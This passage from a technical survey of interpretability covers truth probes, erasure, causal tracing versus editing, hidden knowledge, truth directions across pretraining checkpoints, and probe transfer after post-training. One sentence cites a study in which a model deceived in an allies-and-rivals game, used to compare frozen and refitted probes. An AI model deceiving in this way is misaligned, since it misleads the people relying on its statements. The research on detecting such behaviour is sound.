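If erasing a direction changes the model's answers, and erasing random directions of the same length does not, the model probably depends on something along that direction. If the answers stay the same, other directions may still carry the information, as the perpendicular probes on attention heads did. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore fits a new probe after each erasure, erases that probe's direction too, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than chance.

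Erasing the signal a probe reads can require removing a large part of the activation. In the paper's test on a task that requires telling odd counts from even ones, erasing an average of 140 of the 768 dimensions in Pythia-160M lowered a refitted probe's accuracy from 0.98 to 0.54. It also reduced the model's performance by 71%, compared with 2% for erasing random dimensions. On a bracket-matching task, erasing 256 dimensions reduced performance by 92%, but erasing 256 random ones reduced it by 42%. Without the random comparison, much of the damage on this task would have looked like evidence that the model needed the signal. Only four of 16 experiments on models of this size brought the probe down to chance within the limit of 256 erased dimensions.

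### Why the place found by patching may be a poor place to edit

Editing a model at a particular location seems like a natural way to check whether a fact is stored there. If a fact is in layer 6, changing layer 6 should change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of patching in which the second prompt is a corrupted copy of the first. Adding random noise to the subject's starting vectors makes the model lose the answer. For a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers then restored original activations at one token, over a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured

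tracing effect = p(answer | noised subject, restored activations) − p(answer | noised subject)

They edited the same facts with ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing one weight matrix in a feed-forward layer. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. Across the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

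The first of those percentages is weaker evidence than it seems, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. The result is convincing mainly because it held for other methods with more variation to explain. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

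Their explanation is that tracing finds where the model carries a fact during a run, whereas editing depends on where a change would alter the model's output. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the argument to attention heads chosen by probes. They repeated the steering method from *Inference-Time Intervention* on Alpaca-7B and added a comparison with random heads, which the original study lacked. Shifting 16 heads whose probes were accurate made answers more truthful, while shifting 16 random heads along their own mean differences often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

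Wang and Veitch then replaced the mean differences with edits trained to make truthful answers more likely than false ones. Editing random heads this way often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and about as well as editing every head, though the chosen heads kept a small advantage in multiple-choice tests. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were just as effective, and none of the five had an accurate probe. A successful edit therefore shows that a place can control the output, but many places may be able to do so. Trained edits can also create a route that the model did not use before, so the experiment doesn't prove that the chosen heads play no special role in normal operation.

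Studies from 2026 give a mixed picture of tracing as a guide to editing:

- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.98 between tracing effects and editing success across the layers of LLaDA, but only 0.33 for Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers.
- *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found better edits at the layers and words with larger tracing effects.
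- *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) sides with Hase and colleagues and chooses layers by their gradients instead.
- *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) shows that tracing can depend on wording. It placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20 for three versions of the prompt.

The correlation of 0.98 compares layers with each other, whereas Hase and colleagues asked in 2023 whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit that fact. Both results can be true if the same layers suit most facts. In a probing study, then, successful edits at the probe's best layer don't confirm that the fact is there.

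### Do models know more than they say?

Probes often classify answers correctly when the model itself gets them wrong. Many researchers take this as a sign of hidden knowledge. The most careful case for it comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, who define knowledge by how well a score ranks possible answers to a question:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

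This is close to an AUROC computed for one question. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two acceptable answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma-2-9B was more likely to write the acceptable answer than the wrong one in three pairs. When asked whether each answer was right, it gave "True" a higher probability for the acceptable answer in five. A linear probe scored the acceptable answer higher in all eight.

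Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 candidate answers per question and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe beat every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average K was 40% higher in relative terms than the best output score's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama-3-8B to 57% higher for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

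That last result is hard to explain by likelihood. The probe's correct examples were the model's own top answers and its wrong ones came from more random sampling, so a probe that had learned likelihood would have ranked a never-sampled answer near the bottom. But the practical benefit was small, since choosing among the sampled answers with the probe gave 23.7% accuracy, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable one.

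The main weakness is that the probe learned from labelled examples and the output scores did not. Some of the gap may therefore reflect training, and a classifier trained on the output scores might close it. The same objection applies to *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025), which compared Llama models' written estimates of economic statistics with those of a linear model fitted to the activations. The written answers were as good or better for common statistics such as population, but the linear model was much better for rarer ones such as the share of mortgages in arrears. Its average advantage in rank correlation was 16 percentage points in the 8B and 70B models. But it was fitted to true values from other regions, so it may have estimated the statistics from other information the activations encode about each place, even if the Llama model had not stored the statistics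 themselves. The written answers also clustered on a few round values, which limits how well they can rank hundreds of counties.

### What activations add to the output

Two studies from late 2026 also train the method they compare with the probe. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built an error detector from everything available without activations: the prompt, the answer's wording and length, its token probabilities, and its agreement with other sampled answers. They then measured how much AUROC rose when they added a probe's score. The questions were about computer security. In the open-ended task, the model had to supply the catalogue number of a weakness or an attack technique, and an answer counted as an error if the number didn't exist.

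| Task | Model | Without activations | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.0289 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.0596 |

On the open-ended task, the activations added almost nothing despite an AUROC of 0.944. This task is an extreme case, because for Qwen a classifier given only the catalogue number already scored 0.983, which left little room for improvement. The multiple-choice results are more informative, and there the activations did help. Llama's gain fell to 0.0387 when the detector was given the whole response instead of just the chosen option, so part of the original gain came from information that was also in the text.

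Kazei compared probes, which read the activation just before the model began its answer, with classifiers that saw only the question. On all 784 questions in Kazei's own test set, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best such classifier. On questions about obscure facts, it did 2.5 points worse. Both differences were within the noise. But in Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 21 to 25 points on samples from two public question sets. Model size doesn't explain the contrast, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model but had a margin of only about 6 points on one of those sets.

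Llama's large margin over Kazei's baselines shows that the activations carry more information than the question does. Because those baselines contained no output probabilities, the margin doesn't show whether the activations also carry more than the output. The result could therefore fit with the small gap that Gekhman and colleagues found for a larger Llama model. Llama models may represent correctness well and also indicate it in their output when prompted, but nobody has run both comparisons on the same model and questions.

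These results support a modest version of the claim. Trained probes often beat a model's answers and its raw probabilities, and adding activations sometimes improves a strong detector built from the model's output. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the model, the questions and the strength of the baseline.

### A wrong answer can still contain the right information

A probe can be right every time a model is wrong, even if it uses only information that is already in the model's output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha show this with a model that gives each of two answers, A and B, a score called a logit and picks the answer with the higher score.

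| Correct answer | Logit for A | Logit for B | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | A |
| B | 0 | −1 | A |

The model always picks A, so it is wrong whenever the answer is B. Suppose its final activation encodes the correct answer perfectly. A probe is then always right, even when the model is wrong. But the logits also encode the answer perfectly, since B's logit is −1 when B is correct and −2 otherwise, so a cut-off at −1.5 would recover the answer. The information is present in the model's output scores, but the model still makes the wrong choice from them.

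In general, if Z is the correct answer, R the final activation, S the list of logits and Ẑ the model's choice, then

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about Z. The order follows because the model computes S from R, and Ẑ from S, and neither step can add information about Z. In the example, with A and B equally common, the three values are 0, 0 and 1 bit. Comparing a probe with the model's answers concerns the gap between the first value and the last. To show that the output scores lack information, one needs a gap between the first and the second.

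The same thing may happen with factual statements. In the experiment by Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to every conclusion, although a probe could separate the true conclusions from the false ones. With a different cut-off, the difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" might have separated them almost as well as the probe did.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether information is really lost between the final activation and the logits in Pythia-1.4B, on a task of matching names to assignments. They trained one linear classifier on the final activation and another on the logits of the 25 possible answers, using the same examples. They then compared the classifiers' log loss on new prompts, where lower is better and confident mistakes are penalised heavily. On the 193 trials that the fully trained model got wrong, the difference in log loss was −0.007, slightly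 in favour of the logits, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. The activation classifier was right on 14.0% of these trials and the logit classifier on 18.1%.

There was no sign that the activation held more information than the logits, but the test was weak because it had only 20 training examples per answer and the test prompts used a different template. The second-ranked answer in the logits was correct on only 43 of the 193 errors, so the information in the logits did not lie only in that answer.

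A study of hidden factual knowledge should include this comparison. For true and false statements it takes little extra work:

1. Record the logits for "true" and "false" in the same run that supplies the activation.
2. Fit a classifier to those logits with the probe's training examples, so that it can correct a bias towards one answer.
3. Compare it with the probe on new statements, both overall and on the model's errors.

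If the probe still does better, the next check is to train a classifier on the logits of the whole vocabulary, because two numbers may leave out information that the full output contains.

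## How factual components and truth directions form in pretraining

Most of the experiments so far used finished models. To find out when a truth direction appears, researchers probe checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during pretraining. Few developers publish them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses four model families with public checkpoints (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) and samples about 20 checkpoints per model.

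### Probing a series of checkpoints

1. Fix the statements, the token and the split, and use them at every checkpoint.
2. Sweep the layers at each checkpoint and choose one by the same rule every time. Report the score at one fixed layer as well.
3. Fit a new probe at each checkpoint, with the same number of labels.
4. Record which of the facts each checkpoint can complete.

The probe has to be refitted at each checkpoint because the activations for a given statement change throughout pretraining. A probe fitted only to the finished model could fail on an early checkpoint that separates true from false statements along a different direction.

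The best layer can change during training, so a rising curve at one fixed layer might only mean that the signal has moved there. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), a study of how models look up facts stated in the prompt, tests ten OLMo-2-7B checkpoints both at the layer its rule selects for each checkpoint and at layer 16, which the rule selects for the released model. The pattern across layers settled last.

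The OLMo-2 results also show how a sparse or poorly documented series of checkpoints can mislead. Ravulapalli and Chadha report that probe accuracy rose with training in the 1B model (rank correlation 0.85 over 14 checkpoints) but not in the 7B model (0.03). The 7B series had only six checkpoints, all from the first 34 billion tokens. Their published code leaves out the rule for choosing layers, so readers can't check whether these curves follow one layer or several.

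Step 4 matters because early checkpoints know few facts. Suppose a checkpoint knows a share k of them. A probe that separates the known facts perfectly, and gives every statement about an unknown fact the same middling score, has

AUROC = 1 − (1 − k)² / 2

It fails to rank a pair only when both statements concern unknown facts, and AUROC counts each of those ties as half. As k rises from 0.25 to 0.5, AUROC rises from 0.72 to 0.88, although the model represents truth in the same way throughout. The type of probe may matter too. Vicidomini found that a full linear probe outperformed a single truth axis by more when a model could not produce many of the facts. A mean-difference probe may therefore understate what early checkpoints encode.

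### Why predicting text might reward a truth signal

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues propose that models have reason to track truth anyway because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. Detecting that a writer is unreliable therefore helps a model predict the rest of the text.

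The evidence from natural text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled the events mentioned. About 2.1% of the labels were "certainly false". Two mentions from the same article were both false with probability 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected if they were independent. So if one mention is false, the chance that another in the same article is false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%.

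This only weakly supports the hypothesis. In the labelling scheme, an event is "false" if the text says it did not happen, so an accurate sentence like "The minister did not resign" contains a "false" event. The numbers show that negated events cluster, but they don't show whether false claims do.

To study the idea in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues built a task with sequences of four tokens:

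x  y  x′  y′

Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are their attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ and random otherwise. A model that has memorised the facts can check whether y is correct for x and, if it isn't, stop relying on memorised facts to predict y′.

The benefit is easy to calculate. A model that ignores the first pair has to give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over all the others. A model that knows which kind of sequence it is reading can be certain in true sequences and spread its probability evenly in false ones. When there are many possible attributes, this reduces the average loss by

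H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

The saving is 1 bit per sequence at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. If falsehoods are rare, detecting them helps the model little, so we should expect it to learn this slowly.

### What normalisation contributes

The simplest model for this task has one attention head, which gives equal weight to every token so far, and no feed-forward layer. Its vector at the stated attribute is then the sum of one part that depends only on the subject and another that depends only on the attribute. Writing v(France, Paris) for the vector after "France Paris", we get

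v(France, Paris) + v(Japan, Tokyo) = v(France, Tokyo) + v(Japan, Paris)

The statements on the left are true and those on the right are false. A linear probe's scores for the two true statements must have the same sum as its scores for the two false ones, so no probe can put both true statements above a cut-off and both false ones below it. Truth is therefore not linearly readable before normalisation, whatever weights the model has learned.

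Normalisation changes this because the recalled and stated attributes cancel when they match, which makes the vectors for true statements shorter. In a simplified case, the vector for a true statement keeps two terms of size 1, for the current token and its position, so its squared length is 2. A false statement leaves four more terms of size ½, which raises the squared length to 3. The position term is 1 in both cases, but dividing by the vector's length makes it 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true statements and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones. A probe can therefore classify every statement correctly using only this coordinate and a cut-off of 0.64.

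The model uses the same effect in its predictions. The vector is shorter after a true pair, so dividing by its length enlarges the scores for the next attribute and makes the prediction more confident. The prediction is less confident after a false pair, which is what the task rewards.

### Memorisation first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the weights of a one-layer model, including its attention and its starting vectors, on 512 subjects with ρ = 0.99. As training went on, they fitted probes on balanced sets of true and false sequences. They found two phases:

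1. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, the model had memorised the facts. It gave the memorised attribute a probability near 1 even in false sequences, where this was a mistake.
2. After about 7,500 batches, truth became linearly readable, quite abruptly. At about the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the memorised attribute in false sequences.

By then the model had trained on nearly a million sequences, only about 10,000 of them false. A higher ρ delayed the second phase, as the small reduction in loss would suggest, but the phase still occurred at ρ = 0.999. It never occurred when there were no false sequences. This contradicts the result from the simpler model with fixed attention, where a truth direction appeared even without false sequences. When the model can learn where to attend and never sees a false sequence, it learns to ignore the first pair.

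Some details of the mechanism also appeared in the trained model. A probe did no better than guessing before normalisation but succeeded after it. The position of the truth signal varied, however. The one-layer model could compare the first subject and attribute directly at the second subject, so truth did not have to be readable at the first attribute. In four of five three-layer runs, the model made the comparison at the first attribute and copied the result to the second subject in the next layer. A probe at a single token could therefore find the signal in one run and miss it in another, even with the same training data.

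The same two phases appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers with feed-forward layers on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as where people were born. They made false sentences by swapping attributes, and always paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. By the end of training, a probe on the last layer separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly. The mechanism therefore doesn't depend on four-token sequences, but the researchers had built the co-occurrence into the data. They also trained each model on a single relation, so we can't tell from this experiment whether one truth direction would work for several relations.

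### From toy models to real ones

Ravfogel and colleagues tested one prediction of the hypothesis on Llama-3-8B, using sentences about the languages people speak. Placing two false sentences before the prompt instead of two true ones made the correct answer about 4.6 times less likely. However, the model may only be copying a pattern of wrong answers, without representing truth in general.

They also added the mean-difference direction at layer 11, which tended to raise the probability of the correct answer even after false sentences. This is limited evidence that the model normally uses this direction, because the added vector was three times as long as the distance between the class means and they did not compare its effect with that of random directions.

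A more direct test uses Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Each input contained four CounterFact statements. The first three were either all true or all false, and a refitted probe predicted whether they were true or false. For seven of the 15 checkpoints, the table shows the probe's results, the share of final statements that the model completed correctly, and how much more uncertain the model's prediction was after false context than after true context.

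| Training step | Facts completed | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 0.547 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 0.822 | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Here the probe improves while the model is still learning facts, rather than in a sharp second phase. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because real training keeps introducing new facts. They also found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could form, and acknowledge that real text has many relations, logical links between facts, and falsehoods that are far from random.

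The probe seems to lag behind the model's knowledge. If the model knew 24% of the facts at step 3,000, it would know at least one of the three statements before the last in about 56% of inputs. By the formula above, a perfect truth signal would give an AUROC of about 0.91, compared with the measured 0.587. Some of this gap may be noise. An untrained model should score 0.5, so the untrained model's 0.383 suggests either a small test set or near-copies split between the training and test sets.

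The best evidence from a recent model comes from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026). Wu and Wei built over a million true and false statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They made each false statement by replacing the correct answer with another subject's answer. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps" is false because he served in the Army. They split the 37 relations between training and test sets, so each probe was tested on kinds of fact it had not been trained on. They then fitted a linear probe at the last token of OLMo-3 checkpoints, using a million labels each time. The table gives the probes' AUROC.

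| Checkpoint | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in stage 1 (10,000 or 15,000 steps) | 0.714 | 0.823 |
| End of stage 1 | 0.849 | 0.897 |
| End of stage 2 | 0.895 | |
| Released base model | 0.889 | 0.928 |

Stage 1 is the main part of pretraining, and stage 2 is a later round on a different mix of data. In both models, the training after stage 1 closed about 30% of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

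These results show that truth becomes easier to read throughout pretraining, but they don't explain why. The formula predicts the 7B model's rise from 0.714 to 0.895 if the share of known facts grew from 24% to 54% and nothing else changed. Checking which facts each checkpoint could complete would show how much of the rise this growth explains. A shortage of labels can't explain the rise, because the probes used a million. Wu and Wei found that smaller models need many more labels before a probe approaches its best score, and the same may be true of early checkpoints. With only a few hundred labels, a truth direction could therefore seem to appear later than it does.

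The smooth rise may also hide sudden changes, since the study had only six stage 1 checkpoints from the 7B model and five from the 32B. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo-3 at much closer intervals and found that some abilities disappear and return. In one test, the answers to the example sums in the prompt counted upwards, and the model had to solve the next sum rather than continue the count. The 32B model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

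Similar swings appeared when the prompt gave examples of obviously true and false claims and the model had to judge surprising truths or common misconceptions. At some checkpoints, the model judged claims by whether they sounded true. This is compatible with the probe results, because a model's answers also depend on how it interprets the examples. A probe trained on ordinary facts and tested on surprising ones, at the same closely spaced checkpoints, would show whether the truth signal swings too.

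### The components behind an answer in OLMo-7B

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) traced the attention heads and feed-forward layers that recall facts in OLMo-7B. A truth probe doesn't identify these components. The study examined 40 snapshots, taken every 5,000 steps up to step 200,000, and the final model. It used 160 facts from ten relations, in sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa."

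For each token, they worked backwards from the model's prediction and kept only the connections that contributed more than a set amount. A component counts as active for that token if it remains on one of these routes. They then averaged its activity over different sets of tokens to assign it a role:

| Role | Tokens averaged over |
|---|---|
| General | All tokens, over all facts |
| Entity | Subject and answer tokens, over all facts |
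| Relation-answer | Answer tokens, over the facts of one relation |
| Fact-answer | Answer tokens of one fact |

A head qualifies for a role if its average exceeds 0.1. A head that qualifies for several gets the one highest in the table, and one that qualifies for none counts as deactivated. The threshold for feed-forward layers is 0.9.

The labels are not clear-cut, because they depend partly on sentence length. "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa" has about seven tokens, so a head active only at the answer averages 1/7, or 0.14, over the sentence. If every sentence were this short, such a head would be labeled general.

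The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 of the model's 1,024, or from 11% to 41%.

| Role | First snapshot | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | 11 | 99 |

General heads fell from 83% of the active heads at first to 55% at the end, so specialised heads mostly came later. Heads often switched from deactivated to specialised and back. Heads in layers 10 to 18 changed roles less often than heads in other layers, although they switched more for facts about people's names than for facts about places.

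Fact-answer heads changed most. Hakimi and colleagues measured the overlap between two checkpoints by dividing the number of heads they shared by the number that appeared in either. Between the last snapshot and the final model, the overlap was only 0.2 for fact-answer heads. If both had 99 such heads, they would share about 33. Two random sets of 99 would share about ten, so there is some continuity.

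Two features of the study exaggerate this turnover. First, the last snapshot comes after 838 billion tokens and the final model after about 2.7 trillion, so more than two-thirds of pretraining lies between them. Second, a component usually qualifies for the fact-answer role if it is active at one answer token of a single fact, whereas the general role is based on an average over all 160 facts. Some of the switching is therefore probably noise around the threshold.

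Feed-forward layers changed less than attention heads. Most were general throughout, though many moved to the relation-answer role around snapshots 7 and 8, when accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this stability may come from their method, because they used a higher threshold and treated each feed-forward layer, with its thousands of neurons, as one component. A layer's 32 attention heads might look equally stable if treated as one component. The result doesn't show that the facts stored in feed-forward layers stay in the same place.

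### Why the model learned places before names

OLMo-7B reached 80% accuracy by step 25,000 on the location group, which also includes languages, foods and sports. It did not reach 80% until step 70,000 on the name group, whose answers are authors, film directors and chief executives. The correct name was usually among the model's ten most likely answers well before it ranked first.

The results for name facts may differ from those for location facts because the names are rarer in text, though Hakimi and colleagues describe the name facts as more complex. By their own count, the subjects and answers in the location group appear about 92,000 times each on average in a large text collection, compared with about 2,000 times for the name group. Comparing equally common places and people would show whether the type of fact also matters.

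They also kept only the facts that the final model answered with more than 75% probability. The curves therefore had to end near 100%, and they leave out any fact the model learned and later forgot.

### How the truth signal relates to recall

Both the toy models and OLMo-7B could recall facts long before their internal organisation settled. We can't tell from the OLMo-7B study whether the model's specialised heads create the truth signal. Hakimi and colleagues traced how the model predicts "Ottawa", which happens before "Ottawa" appears in the input. The model can compare the stated answer with the recalled one only at the answer's token or later, so a head that makes this comparison could be missing from the routes they traced.

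The architectures differ too. The simplest toy model has no feed-forward layers, whereas all 32 feed-forward layers in OLMo-7B contributed to answers. The tracing method also doesn't work on Pythia, the model in which Ravfogel and colleagues followed the truth signal, because Pythia runs attention and feed-forward layers in parallel.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, come closest to connecting the two. They tested 230 facts at 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B in six formats, including completing a sentence and judging whether a statement is true. If all formats drew on one store of facts, a fact the model could already recall in one format should be available in a second format as soon as the model became competent at it. They counted the model as competent at a format once it answered reliably for at least 25% of the facts. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases,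 the fact was still unavailable in the second format when the model reached that threshold.

A model may complete "The capital of France is" correctly and still fail to judge a statement about the same fact. The order of learning also seems to matter. The model could generally use a fact in other formats if it had first learned to produce it, as in sentence completion, but often could not if it had first learned to recognise it, as in multiple-choice questions. This fits the idea that a truth signal builds on recall.

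Elhelo and colleagues also searched fully trained models for small sets of heads and neurons that mattered for one fact in one format. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling such a set for a country's official language reduced accuracy in that format by 29–89%, and accuracy on other formats and other facts by at most 8%. Completing a fact and judging it may therefore rely on partly different components. But they tested the model's answers, and a probe might detect that a statement is true before the model's answers show it. Fitting a truth probe to the same facts at the same 105 checkpoints would show whether the signal appears with recall, with correct judgements, or in between.

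## Comparing a model before and after post-training

Most people use only post-trained models, which developers produce by training a base model further on example conversations, human preferences and tasks with automatic rewards. A truth probe fitted to the base model may not work on the post-trained model, but a drop in the probe's score does not necessarily mean that the model has lost any facts.

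Comparing the two versions is easier than comparing unrelated models because post-training starts from the base model's weights. Each coordinate of the residual stream starts post-training with the role it had in the base model, so a researcher can apply the same probe to both versions without first mapping one's activations onto the other's.

### Four measurements

A frozen probe keeps the direction and threshold fitted on the base model. Applying it to the post-trained model shows whether true and false statements still separate along that direction, but it misses a signal that has moved elsewhere. If every score shifts by the same amount, the probe's accuracy also falls, but its AUROC doesn't.

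Refitting a probe from scratch on the same statements measures how well a linear probe can separate the classes after post-training. It can't show whether the direction has changed, and the refitted probe may succeed by using a different cue. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives an example from the game with allies and rivals, where the probes' training trials did not distinguish truth from the required answer. The paper compares 12 pairs of wordings under which the model deceived about equally often. The median difference in AUROC within a pair was 0.335 for the refitted probes and 0.025 for the frozen probe, based on the ten pairs where the frozen probe had both scores.

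The angle between the old and new directions measures how far the direction has turned but, like any cosine similarity, can't by itself show whether the change matters.

Patching between versions takes an activation from the first version as it processes a true statement and puts it into the second version as it processes a false one. If the answer changes to "TRUE", the second version can use what the first one encoded. Of the four measurements, only this one tests whether a model can use the encoded information. But a failure may only mean that the second version can't handle activations from the first. A useful control is to patch in the first version's activation for the same false statement, which should leave the answer unchanged.

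The frozen and refitted probes are most informative together:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The old direction still separates true from false |
| Falls | Holds | The signal moved, or the noise around it changed |
| Falls | Falls | The distinction became harder to read linearly |
| Holds | Rises | The classes moved apart, partly in a direction the old probe misses |
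| Holds | Falls | The new probe had too few labels or overfitted |
| AUROC near 0 | Holds | The old probe reads something that now runs opposite to truth |
| AUROC holds, accuracy falls | Holds | The scores moved past the old cut-off |

When the accuracy of both the frozen and refitted probes falls, the next step is to check whether the model can still complete the facts. A refitted probe should rarely do worse than a frozen one, because refitting can recover the old direction, but this holds only when the test statements resemble the ones used for refitting.

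Post-trained models usually receive text in a chat format, and the formatting alone can make a probe fail. If the base model receives plain text and the post-trained model receives chat-formatted text, the comparison mixes a change in the weights with a change in the input. It is better to give both models plain text first and then test the chat format separately.

### What a rotation costs

Suppose the average activations of true and false statements lie 3 standard deviations apart along the base model's probe, with equal noise in every direction. Post-training then turns the line between the two averages by an angle φ without changing its length. The frozen probe picks up only the part that still lies along its own direction:

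separation = 3 cos φ

AUROC = Φ(3 cos φ / √2)

| Angle | Separation | AUROC of the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.983 |
| 30° | 2.60 | 0.967 |
| 45° | 2.12 | 0.933 |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.856 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.500 |

A refitted probe would have an AUROC of 0.983 at every angle. After a 30° turn, the frozen probe's AUROC is only slightly lower, partly because AUROC changes little when the classes are already well separated. If the classes were only 1 standard deviation apart, the same turn would lower AUROC from 0.760 to 0.730.

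When noise is unequal across directions, the angle between the old and new differences in class means is a poor predictor of how well a frozen probe will work. In the two-dimensional example used to introduce LDA, the class means differed by (2, 0), and the corrected probe x₁ − 0.8x₂ had an AUROC of 0.99. Turning this difference by 30° one way gives (1.73, 1). The frozen probe's AUROC falls to 0.86, and a refitted probe reaches only 0.90, although the means are as far apart as before. Turning the original difference by 30° the other way gives (1.73, −1), and the frozen probe does slightly better than before the turn.

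The measured angle also includes sampling error. If two researchers estimate the same mean difference from separate samples, the cosine between their estimates will be roughly

Δ² / (Δ² + 2d/n)

where Δ is the distance between the class means, d is the number of coordinates, n is the number of statements in each class, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. For Δ = 3, d = 4,096 and n = 500, the cosine is about 0.35, which looks like a rotation of 69° even though nothing has moved. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, so the error is usually smaller. With 100 directions it would be about 17°. Using the same statements for both versions cancels some of it, and comparing two halves of the data within one version shows how much is left.

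### A test of rotation with harmful requests

The most thorough measurements of rotation concern whether a request is harmful, not whether a statement is true. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted logistic regression probes on four base models using 450 prompts. The safe prompts also contained alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled version that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1.

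| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Base probe on base model | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
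| | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The last three columns give AUROC. No frozen probe scored more than 0.011 below its result on the base model, but a probe trained on the successor itself always scored higher than the frozen one. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, the frozen probe gained 0.027 and still scored 0.025 below the new probe, because the classes had become easier to separate. Comparing the frozen probe only with its base-model score would not show this gap.

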